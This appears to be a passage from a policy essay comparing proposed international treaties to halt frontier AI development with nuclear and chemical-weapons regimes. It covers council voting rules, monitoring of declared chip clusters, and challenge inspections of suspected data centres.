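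A state that disliked an amendment to the MIRI draft could withdraw, but it would have to give a year's notice and help neutralize its own large chip clusters, according to a MIRI post about countries outside the coalition. If it then pursued superintelligence, the coalition could still respond with sanctions, sabotage or the seizure of hardware.

MIRI's earlier ISIA draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It*, has nearly the opposite rules. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on its 15-seat council but have no veto. The other ten members would serve two-year terms, with five elected each year. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the director-general would need two-thirds. Since the quorum is also two-thirds, the ten elected states could hold a valid meeting with none of the five present, and could dismiss the director-general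 even if all five voted against it. The United States, China and Russia all seem very unlikely to agree to this.

The ISIA draft sets stricter rules for amendments than its successor does. A third of the parties must support an amendment before the organization considers it, and any party can block it. If the council recommends the amendment, a party that does not respond within 90 days is counted as consenting, so a government could not hold it up through inattention alone.

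### How the IAEA fills its Board

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors each year designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. If those ten leave any of eight world regions without a seat, the Board adds the most advanced state in each of those regions. In practice, this produces 13 designated members. The General Conference elects 22 more under regional quotas, for a total of 35. Elected members serve for two years and cannot immediately run again for the same kind of seat. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can keep choosing them, and the leading nuclear states take part in that decision as sitting members.

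*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces this formula to negotiations that began in 1955. The first US draft had 16 seats: five for the main contributors of material and technical help, five for other leading producers, and six for elected states. Israel called the method tortuous. Burma feared a monopoly, and Egypt wanted proof from countries that claimed to be advanced. Belgium, which then controlled the uranium mines of the Congo, answered that producers of raw material deserved seats by right, because the agency could not exist without them. A group of 12 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and India, settled on 23 seats spread over the eight regions.

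An AI treaty could apply the same principle by giving council seats to the states most advanced in AI. The council's membership could then change as the technology spread, without a treaty amendment. But Egypt's question would apply here too, since governments could measure progress by chips owned, chips made, researchers employed or the quality of their best model. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by naming its two members.

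The first formula also tends to last, because the states that benefit from it have to agree to any change. IAEA members enlarged the Board in 1963 and again in 1973, and an amendment adopted in 1984 made room for China among the designated members. In 1999 they approved a further enlargement, to 43 seats, which is still not in force. Two-thirds of all member states must accept it, according to an IAEA leaflet. That is about 120 of roughly 180 members, and that number rises as more countries join. States that accept a small AI council on the understanding that it will grow later should therefore write the timetable for growth into the treaty.

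### How the OPCW differs

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all parties elects the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council for two-year terms. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean has seven, eastern Europe has five, and the group of western European and other states, which includes the United States, has ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Within each region, some seats go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries. No state has a permanent seat or a veto.

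Even a major power can lose its seat under this system. Russia failed to win re-election in November 2023, when Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania took the open eastern European seats, but it stayed in the convention. So governments can sometimes tolerate exclusion from a council, although Russia had far less at stake in the OPCW than the United States or China would have in a body that controlled their AI industries.

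| Council | Seats | Ordinary decisions | Stricter rule | Votes that can stop an ordinary decision, if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Executive Council | 2 at first | Consensus | – | 1 |
| ISIA draft, Executive Council | 15 | Majority | Two-thirds to appoint or recall the director-general | 8 |
| IAEA, Board of Governors | 35 | Majority of those present and voting | Two-thirds of those present and voting on the budget | 18 |
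| OPCW, Executive Council | 41 | Two-thirds of all members on matters of substance | – | 14 |

The IAEA's rule makes action much easier than the OPCW's. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. China and Russia voted against. Under the OPCW's rule, the same resolution would have needed 24 votes and would have failed. The OPCW's council also acted over Russia's objection in July 2020, when it condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons with 29 votes, one more than it needed. Both councils were dealing with a weaker country, so neither vote is good evidence that a majority could restrain a great power.

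### The Baruch Plan and the veto

In June 1946 the United States proposed removing the great powers' veto over punishment for breaking a weapons treaty. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onward, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

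The Soviet Union rejected the American plan. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and work out controls afterwards, and he would not give up the veto. Moscow expected the United States and its friends to have a majority on any international body and to use it against Soviet industry. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

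The veto was one of several obstacles. The Soviet bomb project was already under way, and Moscow disliked both foreign ownership of its mines and a sequence that left the Americans armed in the meantime. Mayhew describes six years of almost fruitless debate in the commission over how much inspectors could see and measure, until the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original American proposal, thought Baruch's demand pointless because if a great power broke the treaty, other states would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule was.

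The MIRI draft would let each of the two powers block a council decision against itself, as Gromyko wanted. The ISIA draft would not, which was Baruch's position. The events of 1946 suggest that a state which expects to be in the minority will not accept majority rule over its most important weapons programme. China could reasonably expect to be in the minority in most councils with many American allies, and the United States could expect the same in some others.

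### An illustration of the odds

A simple calculation shows how the number of members and the voting rule affect a council's ability to act. Suppose that each member blocks any given proposal with probability p, independently of the others. In a council of n members, consensus then succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The figures below use p = 0.1, which is an arbitrary choice for illustration and not an estimate for any real council.

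| Members | Rule | Chance that a proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Consensus | 81% |
| 5 | Consensus | 59% |
| 15 | Consensus | 21% |
| 15 | Two-thirds | 99.8% |
| 15 | Two-thirds, including two named members | 81% |

Scher and colleagues are right to keep the council small if it must decide by consensus. But a large council is slow only when every member has a veto. Under a two-thirds rule, a council of 15 would pass almost every proposal, because it would take six members to block one.

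Allies vote together, and a proposal that helps one rival often hurts the other, so real votes are not independent. Suppose the 15 members split into an American bloc of eight and a Chinese bloc of seven, and each bloc votes as one and objects to a tenth of all proposals. Neither bloc has the ten votes a two-thirds majority needs, so a proposal passes only when both support it, which happens 81% of the time. The large council then acts no more often than a council of two. Diplomats also rewrite proposals until they can pass, trade votes and withdraw texts that are likely to lose, so a council's record of adopted decisions is a poor measure of how often its members disagree.

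A p of one tenth might be too high for routine technical questions and much too low for an inspection of a military data centre. If two rivals each independently objected half the time, only a quarter of proposals would pass.

### Should two powers control the council?

Scher and colleagues justify a two-member council on grounds of leverage, speed and assurance. They are largely right about leverage, since a halt without the United States or China would fail. But other countries have leverage too. MIRI's post on outsiders counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players and notes that two South Korean companies and one American firm dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. If control of a bottleneck earns a state its seat, the Dutch and the South Koreans can argue for one as Belgium did in 1956. The draft would let the council admit them, but its consensus rule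 would give each new member a veto, so the two founders would have good reason not to admit anyone.

The post also proposes that the coalition use its leverage to bring in other states. It would offer them access to its computing clusters, technical assistance and help with costs, and it would penalize those that stay out with trade restrictions and import bans on their AI services. These measures might well get governments to sign, but a halt also needs them to search for hidden chips and monitor their own researchers, and a government that signed under pressure may do as little of this as it can. The post warns that laboratories and scientists could move to countries outside the agreement, and they could also move to member states that enforce it weakly.

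The argument from speed conflicts with the results above, and a bigger council could still meet without serious delay. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* generally call for at least 72 hours' notice of a new meeting, and the ISIA draft would give 15 states 24 hours to seek consensus on technical changes before they vote. Reaching agreement takes longer than calling a meeting, and the two essential governments currently disagree about a lot. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a meeting at which an international scientific panel on AI presented its first report. The United States sent a working-level delegation, whose speaker stressed adoption and economic growth. Supporters of the MIRI draft can reply that any government that signed a halt would already be frightened of superintelligence and much more willing to compromise.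 This is plausible for the first months of a treaty but less certain for the tenth year, when the danger may seem remote and the commercial cost of the halt has grown.

Assurance is the strongest of the three reasons, but it doesn't justify everything Scher and colleagues conclude from it. To be sure the other is complying, each power needs its own inspectors, all the data, and a way to block changes that would stop it from monitoring the other, which a veto provides. Each power can have all three even if Brazil, India and France also vote.

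One objection is that the treaty would lack legitimacy, because two countries would make rules restricting every country's industry and research to reduce a danger they all face. India raised a similar objection to the draft IAEA Board in 1956, when its delegate warned that control by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before. One reply is that people in countries without a seat would still be better off under an unequal halt than under an uncontrolled race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to this reply, since 191 states have joined it even though it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. But those states knew the terms they were accepting, and the nuclear powers cannot impose new ones on them. Their joining is good evidence that states will accept unequal duties, but it gives little reason to think they would let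 two other countries rewrite those duties later.

A compromise could keep both vetoes and add voting members. In a council of 15, decisions could require a two-thirds majority that includes the United States and China. Under the table's assumptions, 81% of proposals would pass, the same share as in a council of two, because six of the 13 additional members would have to object to block a proposal that both powers supported, and that would almost never happen. The Montreal Protocol's fund is a precedent for requiring separate groups to agree. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it, and if they fail to reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group.

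The strongest reason to include the additional members is that they could stop Washington and Beijing from privately agreeing to raise their own limits. They could also hold up an urgent restriction that both powers wanted, and sensitive information would reach 15 governments instead of two. The treaty could reduce that exposure by showing the raw data only to the two powers and letting the full council vote on summaries, although the other members would then be voting partly on trust. Deadlock between the United States and China would remain possible under any rule that gives both a veto, but judging by 1946, neither is likely to join without a veto.

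## Routine monitoring of declared data centres and chips

The council would depend on information from the sites that hold the chips, and most of it would come from routine work at sites that governments have already declared. A declaration is a state's own statement of which data centres and chips it has and how it uses them. Inspectors compare it with an inventory, which is a count of the items themselves. Under continuous monitoring, staff or instruments watch a site around the clock. A routine inspection is a visit under standing rules that requires no suspicion of a violation. Suspected sites, including undeclared ones, require a separate procedure.

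### One data centre under the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, a commercial data centre with 20,000 H100s that runs chatbots for business customers would be a "covered chip cluster". Scher and colleagues use this term for any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Few home internet connections come near that speed, so hobbyists would not form a cluster by accident.

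On the day the agreement takes effect, owners report their clusters to their own governments. Scher and colleagues sketch a schedule in which domestic officials and foreign inspectors go to every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents that same day to stop anyone from removing chips. Within 120 days, each government gives the CTB, the agreement's secretariat, a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

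A large data centre can stay where it is, under its current owner, if inspectors can secure it. A university with 200 chips would have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state spreads its chips across too many sites, the CTB can tell it to consolidate them further.

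When the owner wants to sell 2,000 old chips, the government notifies the CTB at least 14 days before the move. The chips cannot leave until the CTB approves, and inspectors may watch the transfer. In an emergency, the chips can move without prior approval, and the CTB checks the move afterwards. As in the ISIA draft, broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction, because someone might repair them.

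The 120-day deadline is unrealistic for small clusters. It applies to all of them, but Scher and colleagues' schedule allows two years to find those with between 16 and 100 chips. Many governments acting in good faith would therefore be in breach by the fifth month. A longer deadline for small clusters would reduce safety only slightly, because these clusters would take the longest to train anything dangerous.

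Use is harder to check than location. At 40% of their peak speed, the 20,000 chips in the example would reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 35 hours. That is 1.6% of a 90-day reporting period, so an inspector visiting once a month could easily miss the whole run. The draft therefore requires continuous on-site verification at every covered cluster. If the CTB decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about a site, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or instruments confirm that they stay off.

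### Approving a training run

Suppose a customer of this data centre wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, a size for which the draft requires approval. CTB staff read the submitted code and data under supervision, at the site if necessary, and a log records what they open. They can refuse the run if they don't get enough access. They also agree in advance on small changes the developer may make during the run.

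The American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and they can ask for modifications. They check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, a list of permitted techniques that the CTB maintains. A method that is not on the list would suggest that someone has been doing forbidden research. During training, the CTB can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. It can pause single runs or whole classes of runs. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away.

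The power to pause training would be of little use at a large site. Using all 20,000 chips, the site would finish training the medical model in under two hours, before anyone had properly tested a checkpoint. The same run would take about three days on 500 chips. The draft lets the CTB limit how fast chips operate, and the CTB would probably have to use this power to make monitoring effective.

Article IV sets no deadline for inspectors and does not require them to explain a refusal. An inspector could delay a foreign company's product indefinitely for commercial reasons, and the company's government could do little except raise a dispute. A time limit and written reasons would reduce this risk without weakening the safety check.

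Reading the code shows what a developer says it will run, but not whether the chips are running it or whether the data comply with the rules. For the data, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors log and review what goes into a run. If the rules limited training on AI-written text, for instance, inspectors could use software that detects such text. This software makes mistakes, so a positive result would be a reason to question the developer, not proof of a breach. The monitoring methods are meant to check that the chips are running the approved code.

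### What each monitoring method can establish

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying an AI agreement. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only three include re-running declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates the maturity of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty most needs are generally the least mature. The table uses these ratings where they exist.

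| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | The declared chips are there and nobody has moved or rewired them | Reveals almost nothing about the computation | Ready |
| Power use of the whole site | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Other heavy computing looks similar | Ready as a coarse check |
| Current probes on individual chips | Whether a chip is training, or doing something undeclared | Tested on one chip at a time | Laboratory tests |
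| Limits on network speed | Groups of chips cannot easily train together | Each group can still train alone | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative inside chips |
| Meters and locks inside chips | How much computation a chip has done, and of what kind | The owner has years of physical access | Needs research and development |
| Re-running declared work | Samples of the declared work are genuine | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Needs research and development |

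#### Electrical measurements

Training and inference (running a finished model) use electricity differently. In training, the chips repeatedly stop processing data to update the model's weights, and each pause causes a short dip in power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of this data, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it.

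The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which mixed small updates to a few added weights into ordinary inference, was the hardest to catch. Software with no prior examples of this disguise caught it in 48–88% of cases, depending on the model, and in at least 98% after the researchers added a rule that looks for the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, which is not much of a deterrent, because even at the slowest of these speeds the 20,000-chip data centre would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days.

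A treaty agency could learn the pattern of current a chip draws during declared work and treat any other pattern as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200. The monitor learned only from recordings of a chip that was idle or running a small language model, with no examples of training. It still detected all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

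These results are impressive, but the test conditions were far from those of a working data centre. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 an hour. The true rate could be quite different, since the chip was idle for most of the test. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by reacting only when many chips raise an alarm together, as they would in a large training run, but nobody has shown that this works. Kimpson also used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and disguises that did not adapt to the monitor.

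The operator can also sabotage the monitor while it is learning. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms and still caught undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips during the recordings and later test the monitor with well-disguised training of their own.

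Meters for a whole building are easier to install but less informative. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of a large training run in a site's total power use. They could find training hidden among declared inference, but only in simulations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), they asked how much hidden computation would be consistent with a given power record. According to Kimpson, the answer becomes much more precise if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

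#### Limits on network speed

Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange large updates, while a chatbot mostly sends and receives text. The CTB could therefore allow fast connections within a small group of chips and only slow ones between groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of 128 chips whose outside link can carry a chatbot's text but not training updates.

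A group that size could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months. Speed limits would give inspectors more time to notice a violation, so monthly visits might again be useful, but monitoring would still be necessary. Speed limits are also becoming less effective. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also found no published analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate work. The MIRI draft would ban research on such distributed training, partly to keep speed limits effective.

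#### Meters inside chips

Chips could in principle report their own activity. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its makers designed the counters to find faults, and the owner's software can read and falsify them. Chips with secure meters, or with locks that stop them when a licence runs out, do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the new hardware. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

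Ansari argues that such a mechanism need only meet the standard the IAEA applies to its seals, which a determined state can break but not without leaving evidence. A government with good laboratories could open and alter a few chips, but it could hardly do this to thousands unnoticed. It could do far more damage by planting a weakness at the factory, because every chip from that production line would have it.

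#### Re-running declared work

In what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", the operator keeps a record of everything its chips do. Verifiers confirm the record and calculate what is left over:

unexplained computation = what the chips could have done − verified work

A site passes if the computing capacity not accounted for by verified work is too small for a forbidden run. At the 20,000-chip data centre, verified work would have to account for more than 98.4% of quarterly capacity.

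Nobody has to repeat all of this work. The operator hands over a record of its inputs and results, and the verifier repeats a random sample to see whether the results match. If a fraction f of the record is false and the verifier repeats k equal segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

To hide a run at the limit, the operator in the example would have to falsify 1.6% of the quarter's record. By repeating about 185 segments, the verifier would then have a 95% chance of finding a false one, provided that repeating a false segment always reveals it. The operator must also hand over the record before it learns which segments the verifier will choose.

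The verifier needs independent evidence of what data went in and out of the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes tapping the cables between servers and keeping random samples of the traffic. Tapping individual chips would give better evidence but would be very difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a way to record a digital fingerprint of all the traffic in and out of a cluster, even if there is no processor that both sides trust. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the record of the traffic without disclosing the data.

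Repeating the work still requires a data centre that both sides trust with the operator's models and customer data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Even with good statistics, the method would fail if the United States would not send a company's model to a machine that Chinese engineers had helped build.

#### If the methods are not good enough

In an August 2025 talk, Scher said research on verifying chip use was at an early stage. Studies from 2026 have improved the evidence, especially for electrical measurements, but they haven't shown that any combination of methods works on a large site against a hostile government. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident, and expect inspectors, cameras, measurements, on-chip mechanisms and re-running computations to be sufficient together, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal,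 commercial or political obstacles.

Those obstacles matter most for a shutdown. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre has no power, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that cutting the power also ends the owner's income from running existing models. A government facing this loss will press the CTB to declare weak methods adequate. The treaty should therefore set a detection standard before it takes effect, such as a minimum chance of catching a run at the limit, so that the CTB does not have to choose one under pressure.

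All these methods are meant to detect training, and they do not show whether someone is using a legal model for forbidden research, such as designing a better training method. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously pose this problem, but models have improved a great deal since. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes automatic screening of all prompts and answers on monitored chips. This would be much more intrusive than a current probe, because the software would read customers' conversations.

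### How the IAEA does it

IAEA safeguards are the nearest precedent for this routine. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares all its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and regularly reports changes. Inspectors normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched to higher levels, and may make some visits unannounced. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If a seal on a container is intact, an inspector does not have to measure the contents again.

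The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras (about two per facility), about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures Scher and colleagues quoted in 2025. For weapon-ready plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. A chip agency would have to work much faster, since the data centre in the example could break the main rule in a day and a half.

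Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because each one has a serial number and is either in its rack or missing. Nuclear plants lose small amounts of material in pipes and waste, so the IAEA often has to judge whether a discrepancy is a theft or a measurement error.

The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements had a serious gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which about 140 states now apply. It requires states to declare more, including research and the manufacture of key equipment, and gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond those where the state has declared nuclear material. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough for another building on a site they are already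 visiting. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, because a company could hide a cluster next to a declared one.

Enrichment plants are the closest nuclear equivalent of a data centre, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. In the early 1980s, several countries with such plants agreed to let IAEA inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice. The inspectors look for changes to the pipes that would allow higher enrichment, while the owners keep the centrifuge design secret. This shows that an agency can check how a plant uses its equipment without learning how the equipment works. Chips would be harder to check, because an operator can switch a chip from inference to training with a command, while rearranging pipes takes time and leaves visible traces.

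An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that a chip has departed from its declared work. Kimpson compares this to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads the agency to ask questions but is not yet a finding of guilt. The operator may have made an error or had a good reason to change its plans. A treaty with automatic monitors would need rules for responding to alarms, including how quickly an operator must answer and whether the chips may keep running in the meantime.

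### Military and intelligence data centres

Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest to monitor. Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the CTB use more automated monitoring at these sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect some agencies to want no monitoring at all, but insist that someone must still verify the sites. They leave the details to negotiation.

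The usual compromise is managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets. The Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both provide for it. In an inspection of a suspected chemical weapons site, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and inspectors may choose at random which rooms to see. These measures do not hide a chemical reactor, but in a data centre the computers that the host would cover or log off are what the inspectors need to check.

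Inspectors could still learn a good deal under managed access. With the screens covered, they could count the racks, compare serial numbers with the register, seal any chips that are switched off, and confirm that equipment on the cables limits how fast data moves between groups of chips. They could also watch the exits. For 13 years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stay at the gates of former missile plants. They did not enter the plants, but they weighed and sometimes x-rayed vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

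Showing what the chips are computing would be much harder. Kimpson's method requires a recording of every kind of permitted work, so an intelligence service would have to run its secret programs in front of the inspectors. Gargiulo and Kulp's method only detects whether a chip is training, which reveals less. But they note that other researchers have used physical measurements to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, so the probe might itself be used for spying. A coarser recording might contain fewer secrets, although nobody seems to have tested that. Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked nearly as well with a recording 256 times coarser.

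Lighter monitoring of sensitive sites would make cheating easier, because a government could label any data centre as sensitive and cheat there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states would also object if American and Chinese military sites got lighter checks than an Indian or Brazilian company's data centres. The veto makes the inequality worse, because the United States or China could use it to block an order to switch off its own military data centre.

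A small fixed allowance for secret computing would be fairer than a special category. Each state could exempt the same number of chips from use monitoring, few enough that a forbidden run would take a long time. If the run had to take a year, the allowance would be about 80 H100s per country. One rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips has more computing power than that, and no major military is likely to accept so little. The alternative is to let rivals see more of what military chips do, and neither the United States nor China has ever given the other that kind of access.

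## Challenge inspections of suspected sites

A government may not declare all of its data centres. The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. Completeness is much harder to establish, because inspectors can match every chip in a declared building to the register without learning whether another building is missing from it.

If a country has a million H100s and registers 99% of them, the 10,000 unregistered chips could reach the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three days. Even 1,000 could reach it in a month. Officials can work out how many chips are missing by subtracting registered chips from chips sold, but not where they are, so they need a challenge inspection to check a particular place.

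### What can trigger an inspection

Article X of the MIRI draft allows challenge inspections "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". Much of this information would come from a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing, known as national technical means. Satellites can find a large data centre by its power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat, but they are much less useful for finding a small one. With their servers and cooling, 1,000 H100s draw roughly 1.5 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory.

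The draft forbids parties to interfere with one another's technical means or to deliberately hide things from those means. Scher and colleagues borrowed this wording from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, where it mainly protected satellites. Their definition of technical means also includes cyber capabilities. Read literally, the ban might require a government to leave a rival's spying software in its networks. The draft protects only methods consistent with international law, but states disagree about how that law applies to cyber espionage, so negotiators would need to be more specific.

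Whistleblowers could report activity that satellites cannot detect, especially inside military sites. The draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with their families. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and requires the parties to offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Scher and colleagues expect some people in a secret project to come forward because they fear superintelligence themselves. They also considered paying informants, but noted that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

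The asylum offer has precedents. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. But asylum helps only people who leave the country and avoid capture. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, described Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

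The draft also undermines its own reporting channel by requiring the CTB, which must protect informants' identities, to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A Chinese engineer who told the CTB about a secret Chinese project would therefore be telling the Chinese government too, and the details could identify the engineer even without a name. The engineer could go directly to the Americans, as the draft permits, but Chinese prosecutors would probably call that espionage. An exception that keeps such reports from the accused government would fix this.

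Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories that became part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. An offer of asylum gives people a reason to make up claims as well as to tell the truth, so someone has to check what they say on site.

### Who can start or stop an inspection

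The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The director-general checks that the request is complete and prepares a team. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused take no part in this decision. If both have seats, the inspection goes ahead when at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

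The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours of the request, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote. If the council approves, the team must reach the country within six days of the request. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and they continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them.

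The test-ban treaty is also stricter about evidence. An inspection request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, information from national technical means, or both, so a whistleblower's testimony is not enough. This is reasonable for nuclear explosions, which shake the ground and may release radioactive gas. A training run does neither, so a halt treaty needs a broader rule, such as the one in the MIRI draft.

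Under the MIRI draft, any party may request an inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The host country must then give access within 24 hours to inspectors that both it and the accuser accept. The ISIA draft in If Anyone Builds It has almost the same procedure but requires approval from only a majority of its 15-member council. Both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

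| Treaty or draft | Votes needed | Council's deadline | Does an accused member vote? | Deadline for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 to stop | 12 hours | No | Inside the site within 108 hours of reaching the country |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 to approve | 96 hours | No | In the country within six days of the request |
| ISIA draft | 8 of 15 to approve | None | Yes | Inside the site within 24 hours of approval |
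| MIRI draft | 2 of 2 to approve, at first | None | Yes | Inside the site within 24 hours of approval |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands. It then has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site, and the two sides can negotiate for another 72 hours over where the boundary runs. Together with the notice, these 108 hours could give the host five days' warning. That may be acceptable for nerve agents, which leave traces in soil and on equipment, but a data centre's staff could erase their records in minutes and remove the hardware in a night. A thousand H100 chips fit in 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes, which one large lorry could carry.

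Twenty-four hours is therefore a sensible limit, but only if someone watches the exits in the meantime. The MIRI draft lets officials from a party search any person or vehicle leaving the site. The chemical convention exempts people on foot and private cars, which would be a mistake for AI because a trained model can fit on a drive in someone's pocket. The draft does not explain how foreign officials would reach a remote site in the first few hours. Searches at the exits also couldn't stop anyone from sending the model out over a cable.

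The rule that both sides must accept the inspectors could become a second veto, even under the ISIA draft's majority rule. Under both drafts, the secretariat would keep lists of approved inspectors, which helps if approval is final. The chemical convention's general rules address this by letting a state object to an inspector only before it receives notice of an inspection. Its challenge teams also exclude nationals of the requesting and inspected states. A halt treaty could copy both rules.

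### When the accused member has a veto

In a hypothetical case, American satellite images show new cooling equipment at an old factory in Sichuan, and an informant claims the building holds 5,000 unregistered chips. The United States requests an inspection, and China denies the claim and objects to the inspection.

Under the chemical convention's rule, China's objection would achieve little, because China would have to persuade 31 of the 39 other members to call the request abusive within 12 hours. The team would set off, though China could still delay it at the boundary. China could also cover equipment and log off computers under managed access, but keeping the inspectors out altogether would break the treaty.

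Under the test-ban rule, China would need only 20 of the other 49 members to vote against or abstain to block an inspection, and it might well find them. The share of the IAEA's Board that voted against Iran in June 2025 would equal about 28 votes on a 51-member council, two short of the 30 needed, and China has far more influence than Iran.

Under the MIRI draft, China could vote to block an inspection of a suspected site on its territory. It could also avoid a vote by repeatedly asking for more evidence, because the council has no deadline. The United States could block an inspection of a suspected site in Nevada in the same way. Delegating inspections to the CTB would not solve this, since either country can veto the CTB's decisions too. Each could also protect friendly countries. Brazil could not block any inspection, and its request to inspect a site in Russia or Israel would need the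 agreement of both China and the United States.

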